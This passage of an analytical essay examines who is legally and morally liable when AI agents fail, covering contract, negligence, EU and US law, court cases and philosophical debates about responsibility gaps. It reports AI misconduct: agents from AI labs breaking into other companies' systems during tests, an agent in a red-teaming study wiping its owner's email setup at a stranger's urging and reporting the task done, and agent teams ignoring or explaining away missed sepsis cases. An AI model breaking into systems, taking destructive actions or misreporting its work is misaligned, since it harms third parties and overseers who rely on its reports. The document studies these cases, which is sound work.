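### What a claimant must prove

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Usual defendant | Stages a court examines most |
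|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, a breach of it and a resulting loss | The other party to the contract | Any stage the contract covers |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care and harm that results | Any company or person involved | Design, development and operations |
| Product liability | A defect and harm that results, of a kind the law covers | The maker of the product or of a component | Design, development and updates |
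| Employer's or principal's liability | A wrong by someone acting for the defendant, in the course of that work | The organisation that person acted for | Mostly operations |
| Regulatory duties | A breach of the rule, which a regulator usually has to prove | Whoever the statute names | The stages the statute names |

Negligence is the most flexible of these, but courts in England and most American states rarely let a claimant recover purely financial losses from a stranger. The rental businesses lost trade and staff time but suffered no property damage, so a negligence claim against Railway would probably fail even if the judge thought Railway had been careless.

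Product liability doesn't usually require proof of carelessness. American law recognises defects in design, manufacturing and warnings, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025). To judge a design, courts often ask whether a safer alternative existed, which makes the test similar to negligence. The 48-hour delay on Railway's dashboard would be good evidence that one did.

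American courts still have to decide case by case whether software is a product or a service. Negligence rules normally apply to services. Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. This is debatable, since a self-driving car is still a product.

### The refund loss in court

Suppose the shop and the vendor in the refund example are both in England. The shop would first ask the customer for the £7,800, because someone who receives money by mistake normally has to return it. If the customer had disappeared, the shop would sue the vendor for breach of contract.

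Under English law, a contract for services includes an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill. The shop would call an expert to testify that a competent vendor builds payment tools to recognise repeated orders. The vendor would reply that the shop set no cap and left its alerts unread. If the breach of contract also amounts to negligence, the judge can reduce the damages to reflect the shop's own fault. If the judge assigned 40% of the fault to the shop, the vendor would owe £4,680.

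The contract might then limit the vendor's liability to the £1,200 the shop had paid over the year. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a cap in a supplier's standard terms has to be reasonable, and the judge would consider, among other things, which side could more easily have insured against the loss. If the judge upholds the cap, the exact division of fault hardly matters, because the shop receives £1,200 unless its own share exceeds about 85%.

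The shop could not recover its money through product liability. If the two companies were in Ireland, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive would apply to the payment tool as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property or the loss of data they do not use for work. The shop is a company that lost money, so it would have no claim even though a tool that pays the same refund 40 times looks defective. PocketOS could not have used the directive either, but a family whose agent deleted its photographs could claim the cost of recovering them. The strictest form of liability does not cover wrong payments or deleted business records, which are among the most likely failures of agents.

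### Is a deployer like an employer?

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause at work. In *AI and Liability* (2026), Schneier, a security technologist, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

The incentive argument is strong, but the analogy to an employer's liability is incomplete. Vicarious liability requires that the employee did something legally wrong, and an AI agent cannot do so because it owes nobody a duty of care. Gabison and Xian add that a legal agency relationship requires both sides to agree, which a language model cannot meaningfully do. A court could still hold the deployer liable by treating the agent's actions as the deployer's own.

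A claimant can also look for fault in how the deployer delegated the work. Gabison and Xian use principal-agent theory, which studies what goes wrong when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) and cannot fully observe or control how the agent does it. Two existing legal claims correspond to this problem, negligent selection (choosing an agent without reasonable checks) and negligent supervision (failing to monitor or control it). The supervision required depends on the risk, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

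These claims protect outsiders, so the shop could not use them to recover its own loss. But if the agent had charged a customer £200 forty times, the customer could argue that the shop chose the agent without asking how it handled timeouts, and failed to supervise it, since nobody read the alerts.

Liability is harder to assign when agents use other agents. Gabison and Xian expect courts to treat an agent's choice of other agents as a matter of supervision by the human principal. If nobody can separate how much each of several suppliers contributed to a loss, courts tend to hold each one liable for all of it and let them divide it among themselves. This helps the victim, who needs only one defendant with money, but the supplier of one small component may have to pay first and recover the others' shares later.

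If a system is too opaque to examine, a judge may also infer carelessness from the accident itself. Many claimants would need to rely on that inference, because even the best methods for tracing a failure to the step that caused it often identify the wrong one.

### What courts have decided so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died booked a flight, relying on the airline chatbot's statement that passengers could claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

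Schneier sees the case as a potential precedent for a duty of care over company chatbots. Any precedent would be weak, because a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The passenger sued only the airline, so the tribunal had no reason to consider what the chatbot's supplier owed.

*Mobley v. Workday* comes closer to that question. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday for discrimination. Many employers use Workday's software to screen candidates. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. The ruling concerned Workday, the company, although PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the screening tool as the agent. In May 2025, the court allowed the age discrimination claim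 to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone. If the theory succeeds at trial, suppliers could be directly liable for decisions their customers hand over to them, and a contract that puts all the responsibility on the customer would not protect the supplier from applicants' claims.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defence that users can check the information and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The case concerns a search product, not an agent that acts on someone's behalf. Google also both developed the AI and published the output, so the ruling gives little indication of how a court would divide liability between a developer and a separate deployer.

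Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, concerns a shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, against Perplexity because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the customers had. PYMNTS reports that the case was before the Ninth Circuit appeals court in June. If the ruling stands, an agent builder will need to consider the owner of every system its agent enters as well as the user who sent it there.

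### European duties follow roles

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop a system and market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it under their own authority. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and education.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, test and document it, and design it to keep logs and let people oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and inform the provider.

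The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act would require that the customer be told they were dealing with an AI, but it would not require the shop to appoint anyone to read the alerts.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the shop used its refund agent to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for that use, even though it wrote none of the software. The original supplier would normally have to provide information and technical access. But a supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to hand over its documentation, so the shop could be unable to fulfil its new duties.

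These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build on their models.

### European compensation rules

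The revised Product Liability Directive, unlike the AI Act, entitles victims to compensation. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that the directive counts software as a product and the providers of AI systems as manufacturers, who are liable for a defect without proof of fault. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer.

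Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by updates, or by a lack of the updates needed for safety, if these were within the manufacturer's control. This change suits agents because a new model version can make a safe agent dangerous long after the sale.

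The directive also addresses unequal access to information along the supply chain. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

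Businesses get none of this help. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including claims by companies. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European shop that loses £7,800 therefore has to rely on its contract and its own country's law.

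### American rules and proposals

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If the refund case had happened in California under this law, the vendor could not have argued that the agent itself decided to pay 40 times, but it could still have cited the missing cap in its defence.

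Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, took a similar view on 25 September 2026. He compared agents to tools and said he would resist describing them as actors that "break loose". According to Hennis, Ferguson added that when companies had said that systems had acted beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails showed that the systems had been following instructions.

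That is true only if one describes the instructions broadly. OpenAI told its agents to find and exploit weaknesses in test software, but did not tell them to enter Hugging Face. A rule that bases responsibility on the instruction also works poorly when the instruction was proper and the product was faulty, as when the shop asked its agent to pay a refund it owed.

Hennis divides responsibility more sensibly. In one example, a sales team asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records, and it merges two that belong to different customers. Hennis holds the developer responsible for faulty merging logic, and the team responsible for not testing the instruction and for granting the agent access without a review step.

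Ferguson's remarks are not a rule, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving intent to harm. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, cites reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. He also recalls that Ferguson opposed a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson's positions are compatible because a developer that runs its own agents is in a different situation from one whose customers misuse a general tool.

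The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October, the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

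Lawsuits don't require anyone to predict every failure, but they deter carelessness only if companies can tell what they would be liable for. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. Until courts set more precedents, a developer and a deployer can each plausibly expect the other to pay.

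Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle this, none of which has become law.

| Bill | Whom it would cover | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Developers and deployers | Apply product liability to AI systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | AI companies | Require them to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, autumn 2026 | Developers and operators of agents | Create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents |
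| CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026 | Developers | Make them liable for harm even if they took reasonable care |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developers and deployers. It also has a section on unconscionable limits to liability, which could affect the liability caps in suppliers' standard terms. A committee summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

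The kill switch bill concerns operations. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to hacks by agents. The bill would have been relevant to the four agents in Staufer and colleagues' index that had no documented way to be stopped, though it concerns models, not the products other companies build with them.

According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Liability without fault would spare victims from proving what reasonable care means in an industry with few settled standards. The objection is that a developer cannot foresee or control every use of its model, and may have to charge careful customers for the risks careless ones create. The rule would work better if a developer could recover part of the cost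 from a deployer that ignored its warnings.

In December, House Democrats signalled plans to investigate AI companies and push for new regulation. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Republicans complained instead that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

### Breaches that nobody ordered

The hardest legal dispute concerns AI agents that break into other companies' systems during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the break-in would make them read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached.

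Whether an employee or an AI agent gains the access makes a large legal difference, however. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally requires intentional access without authorisation. An employee can have that intention, and a court can attribute it to the company. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company can usually be guilty of a crime only if a specific employee had the wrongful intent. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

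Three lawyers at Ballard Spahr see a way round this in a part of the CFAA that covers recklessly causing damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company may be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software, and leaves it connected to an outside network. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through computers and did more damage than he intended. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system.

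This argument seems weaker than they suggest, because the provision they cite requires the access to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Robert Morris released his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche allegedly meant to send its update. Both cases show that someone who intends the access can be liable for unexpected damage, but not that someone can be liable without intending the access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, says he would not look to a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present law.

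Repeated incidents may change a company's legal position. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in the same article, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that after several breaches, another is at least a knowing risk. Knowing that something may happen is different from intending it, but the argument becomes stronger as breaches become more predictable. It would carry more weight against a company that restarted a test after its agents had escaped than against one that misconfigured a test without noticing. Anthropic says its models entered three organisations' systems because of a misconfiguration.

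The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation, but they have to prove a violation, and the statute rules out claims for negligent software design. A victim alleging carelessness would do better to sue for ordinary negligence, which requires no intent. Hugging Face, for example, could argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the escape and contained its agents better. It could also argue that the intrusion interfered with its property, which might avoid the rule against recovering purely financial losses.

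Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI over the breach on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

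The gap is therefore mainly in criminal law and the hacking statutes. Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor quoted by Stanciuc, warns that current law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. He may be right about prosecutions, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm thinks state tort law and the FTC's powers could provide civil accountability. Ohm also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, which would remove the need to prove intent or carelessness.

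The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would close part of the gap in criminal liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as covering both operators and developers. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a low standard for a crime because it can cover someone who was merely careless, and it is easier to justify for compensation than for prison.

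### Engineers, executives and the stages the law reaches

Most of these rules apply at the macro level, to organisations rather than individuals. The AI Act requires a deployer to appoint competent people to oversee a high-risk system, but the duty belongs to the organisation, and an appointed person who misses an alert is not liable under the Act. Product liability applies to the manufacturer, and contracts bind the companies that sign them.

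In English and American law, an employee, including an engineer, who negligently injures someone can be personally liable alongside the employer. Claimants seldom pursue the employee, because the employer has more money and is easier to hold liable. In criminal law, the employee can be charged instead of the employer, as in the Uber case, where the prosecutor charged the safety driver and not the company.

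To hold an executive liable, a claimant normally has to show that the executive took part in the wrong or directed it; their position alone is not enough. American food and drug law is stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. No such rule covers AI agents. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison if their companies' agents cause harm, but under his bill a prosecutor would presumably still need evidence of what a particular executive knew.

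The law also covers the stages of the lifecycle unevenly. Design and development receive the most attention because a court can compare the product with a safer one, and poor supervision during operations can also lead to claims. Liability for failures at the requirements stage is harder to establish. No general rule obliges a shop to cap its refunds, and a shop that omits a limit protecting only its own money has wronged nobody else. In court, the omission matters mainly as a reason to reduce the damages the shop can recover.

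Whether individuals are held responsible may depend on what records a company keeps. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that test agents with reduced safeguards to write down the risks, the containment measures and the names of those who approved the decision, because a documented analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. A prosecutor could also use the document to identify whom to question, so a company has a reason to leave the names out if its managers fear being questioned more than they value the defence.

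## Can a failure leave nobody responsible?

A company that leaves names out of its records makes the responsible people hard to find, but they still exist. Some philosophers think an AI system can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, however good the records are. The best-known argument, in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), concerns machines that keep learning while people use them.

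### The argument in four steps

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does on a particular occasion.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what it did.

Matthias starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary products. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Manufacturers transfer control to users through instructions that explain what to expect from the product, but no instructions can list everything a learning machine will do.

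One of the paper's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he or she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias assumes that the elevator cannot be responsible.

The argument also applies to AI agents, although the model inside an agent, unlike this elevator, usually stays the same between releases. Nobody can reliably predict a particular action, because an agent's memory changes as it works, some agents can rewrite their own instructions, and models choose their actions partly at random.

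### Objections to each step

People often have to answer for things they did not control at the time. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parent is expected to explain, even if the parent was at work. Control over the event matters a great deal for blame, but much less for owing an explanation. This is a problem for Matthias, who says "responsible" can mean either being able to explain oneself or deserving reactions such as resentment or praise.

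The claim that nobody has enough control relies on describing the act very precisely. The manufacturer could not know that this executive would wait on that day. But Matthias also insists that a machine learning by trial and error will inevitably make mistakes, so the manufacturer knew that some passengers would wait too long and could have set a maximum wait. Matthias rightly replies that a statistic about errors is no guarantee against them, but people can take precautions without one. In the refund example, the vendor could not know which payment would time out, but knowing that some would was reason enough to build a repeat check.

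Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such an elevator without properly advertising its dangers. Many disputes after an agent fails are about this kind of responsibility.

The premise that machines cannot be responsible is harder to attack. Most philosophers accept companies as moral agents, although a company has no mind of its own, but Porter and colleagues point out that companies, unlike AI systems, consist of people who can choose what to do. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what that kind of choice requires, so this difference may not settle the question. Anyone who wants to hold an AI agent responsible should also explain what the victim would gain from it.

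One can also accept that a failure may leave nobody responsible and deny that this matters. According to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), the philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Matthias also accepts some blameless losses. If a NASA technician steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and the public bears the loss.

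Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that the comparison with bridges assumes agreement on what reasonable care means for AI. Engineers have established standards for a safe bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about the standard for AI.

### Many hands

In the usual form of the problem of many hands, several people did something wrong, but outsiders cannot tell who they were or how much each contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in a 1980 article about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing, using the Therac-25 radiation machine as an example.

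Better records can solve the problem of many hands, but not a true responsibility gap like the one Matthias describes. A complete record of what everyone did and knew would show who approved OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on July 7 and what they had been told. For Matthias's elevator, such a record would show only people who had done their jobs properly.

The distinction is less clear when each person's mistake was tiny. After a very serious failure, a complete record might list 50 people, none of whom deserves more than a mild reprimand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count this problem of "many hands" among the causes of gaps in blame, and note that bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machine learning existed.

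They also argue that "the responsibility gap" is really four problems. The right-hand column applies each to the refund example.

| Gap | What is missing | Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example | The refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented | No gap: both companies left out precautions they could have taken |
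| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to the patient | A possible gap, if nobody at the shop understands why the agent kept paying |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to a public forum | A government that relies on a private company's AI system | Does not arise, because the shop is not a public body |
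| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits | A clear gap: nobody thought that reading the alerts was their job |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. The refund failure has a gap in active responsibility rather than culpability, which existed before the first payment went wrong. An organisation can close such a gap without settling questions about free will or machine minds.

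### Answering for arrangements made in advance

In a September 2026 reply, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility requires control over the particular act. They argue that the person in charge of an agent is answerable for the arrangements made before the agent acted, including its purposes, the limits on its authority, the values it should respect and the conditions under which it must ask a human. That person must then inspect what the agent did and revise the arrangements.

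One example is an agent that answers dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, however, most of the declined requests come from students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would probably have approved each refusal, so reviewing them one by one would not have prevented the harm, but an instruction to protect time for students could have.

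If a student complains, the leader owes an answer. Baum and colleagues distinguish this from deserving blame. The leader might justify the refusals by showing that they were right in the circumstances, or might offer an excuse by admitting that the instructions were inadequate but explaining why nobody could reasonably have noticed. Blame is appropriate only if the leader can do neither.

Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability", because it applies even to someone who did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The leader may have had no opportunity to stop a particular message, but did have an earlier opportunity to guard against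 that type of harm.

The paper also rejects the "pie model", in which responsibility is a fixed quantity, so a larger share for one party leaves less for the others. If both the research leader and the agent's supplier are answerable for a harm, each is fully answerable for it.

This is partly why calculating each company's share of the refund loss seemed to settle so little. The £7,800 is a fixed amount, and the shop should not recover it twice, so somebody has to divide it. The duty to explain is not a fixed amount, so the vendor still has to explain its untested payment tool even after the shop has admitted that it should have set a cap.

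People may not follow this principle when they assign blame, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user less when the story included a negligent developer. A company can therefore look better by drawing attention to someone else's mistake, even if that mistake has no bearing on its own.

### When everyone took reasonable care

This reply is hardest to defend when a failure occurs even though every party took reasonable care to avoid it. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human in charge, so suppose the shop belongs to one person. Suppose also that its agent collects payments, and that the owner has limited what it may charge any customer. The vendor has built and tested a repeat check, and an employee reads the alerts.

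Then a rare hardware fault at the payment company, one that careful maintenance would not have revealed, gives a customer a new account number after each payment. The agent charges this customer £200 forty times, but the safeguards record 40 customers paying once each. Only one payment was due, so the customer is £7,800 short and cannot pay the rent.

By Matthias's argument, nobody is responsible. Baum and colleagues would say that the owner still owes the customer an explanation of what the limits were, why they seemed sufficient and what will change. The customer is entitled to ask because the limits existed partly to protect customers. The vendor probably owes an explanation too, since its check did not recognise the repeats.

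This better describes what most people would expect. An owner who refused to discuss the matter because nobody was at fault would be behaving badly. But the reply does not show that anyone deserves blame, and Baum and colleagues do not claim that it does. Matthias is right that nobody is to blame in this case, though it is hard to see why that should worry anyone if everybody acted well.

Who owes money is a separate question from who is responsible for the failure. The shop should return the £7,800 because the customer never owed it. Baum and colleagues leave open who is liable for the landlord's late fee.

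A more serious weakness is that the owner could give the same reasonable explanation after every failure and never face consequences. Strict answerability therefore amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense only if the owner answers to a forum with the power to impose them. Strict answerability also covers only the kinds of harm that a person's role requires them to guard against, so a completely new kind of harm could fall outside everybody's role.

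Baum and colleagues think people should postpone using agents that nobody can properly oversee for high-risk work. They read the evidence as suggesting that many current agents do not yet meet their conditions for oversight. Someone who uses such an agent anyway is responsible for that decision, however unpredictable the agent's later actions are.

### The accountability vacuum

Critics focus more on whether anyone can obtain an answer for a failure than on whether somebody owes one. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that AI systems' ability to act has outpaced the means of assigning responsibility and repairing harm. They give three causes: no single party controls the whole chain of events, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing laws and norms assume a sequence of human decisions.

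Medsker and Virmani also blame the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without step-by-step instructions, whereas in Kant's philosophy it describes a being that can give itself moral laws. A company that says its system "acted autonomously" may mean only the first but benefit from suggesting the second. They argue that this hides human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. They add that many supposedly autonomous systems depend on largely unseen workers, such as data labellers and junior operators, who correct the system's mistakes and may be held liable for them.

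Medsker and Virmani's claim differs from Matthias's. They write that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's", but they also trace the deletion of a live system to the people who set its permissions, trained it and authorised its use. If those people exist, the vacuum is a failure to hold them to account. That is compatible with the September reply, because a person can owe an answer even if nobody can make them give it.

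The evidence that a failure can leave nobody responsible is mixed. The car rental businesses in the PocketOS case probably have no claim against the cloud provider. But Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and California has prohibited the defence that an AI system acted by itself.

Speed is the least convincing of the three causes. It prevents people from stopping an action in time, but it does not hide who set the agent's limits beforehand.

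### An agent with more than one person to please

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents had email, chat and files, and could run commands on their own virtual computers. In one case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent the researcher did not own, and asked it to keep the secret. The researcher later asked Ash to delete the email.

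Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner, who had not been consulted, had to reinstall the software and found the email still in the online mailbox.

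At least three parties have some claim to be blamed:

- The requester pushed for a drastic action on someone else's account and approved it twice.
- The owner let the agent take orders from other people without restricting what they could ask for.
- The builder supplied an agent that could run any command but could not delete one email.

Shapira and colleagues add the model's developer, whose training produced a model that gave in to pressure. They leave the question of fault open. They say the unrestricted access came from the framework's developers, but they also list it among the project's own choices when describing the setup, so some of the builder's responsibility belongs to the research team.

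In ordinary use, the requester would deserve the most blame, because they knew the account belonged to someone else and had two chances to stop. But in this experiment, the researchers had been invited to cause trouble. The owner's omission would also matter in ordinary use, since anyone who gives an agent an email address should expect strangers to write to it.

The case has too many candidates for blame, as Baum and colleagues predict. It also supports the critics, because each candidate can point to another. Under the pie model, doing so would reduce the candidate's own share of the blame. If we reject that model, the owner still has to explain why a stranger could give the agent orders, despite the requester's misconduct.

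### When a team of agents leaves the check to someone else

Agents can also fail together because none of them treats the overall result as its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made from the same model. In each team, a project manager gave each of eight coders one part of the program. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

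In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both targets, so they had to decide how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

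With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A language model then read the records to see whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all of this less often. When agents in a team noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group may not help in an emergency.

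The study tested several remedies. In the second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance views against misinformation. The table shows the average safety improvement over an ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not statistically significant) | +4.3 |
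| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, adding a safety lead raised teams to the level of a single agent on average, though it did not help Opus 4.1. Group chat helped only some models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for overall safety did not reliably work either, which fits the usual rule of naming one accountable person per task.

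On the recommender, a safety lead alone hardly helped. Combining the lead with a document setting out the safety requirements was the most reliable remedy and recovered about two thirds of the single agent's advantage.

Diffusion, measured by differences in testing, noticing and fixing, also accounted statistically for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender, where the effect was not significant. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed these behaviours, so even the 84% does not prove that the behaviours caused the advantage.

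### Why the responsibility stays with people

If AI systems have tasks but no duties, as Porter and colleagues hold, the coder agents had no duty to neglect when patients were missed, and "diffusion of responsibility" describes only a pattern of behaviour. Human coders could have been responsible for the missed patients and neglected their duty. For example, a nurse who sees a dangerous error still has a duty to speak up, even if she assumes that a colleague will report it.

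The pattern is still a real cause of the failure, but people control the conditions that produce it. Srinivasan and colleagues changed the outcome by changing the team's instructions, without retraining any model. In a real company, someone would likewise decide how to divide the work and whether anyone checks the finished program, and that person is responsible for the decision. The 84% measures how well certain behaviours predict the gap, not how much responsibility has moved to the agents.

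Calling one agent the safety lead does not change this. The lead is a safeguard, like the cap on refunds, and if it misses a danger, the people who relied on it must explain why they thought it was enough. The experiment also makes such failures easier to foresee. A hospital that tests one agent and then deploys nine can now read published evidence that the test may not predict how the team behaves.

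### Agents with different owners

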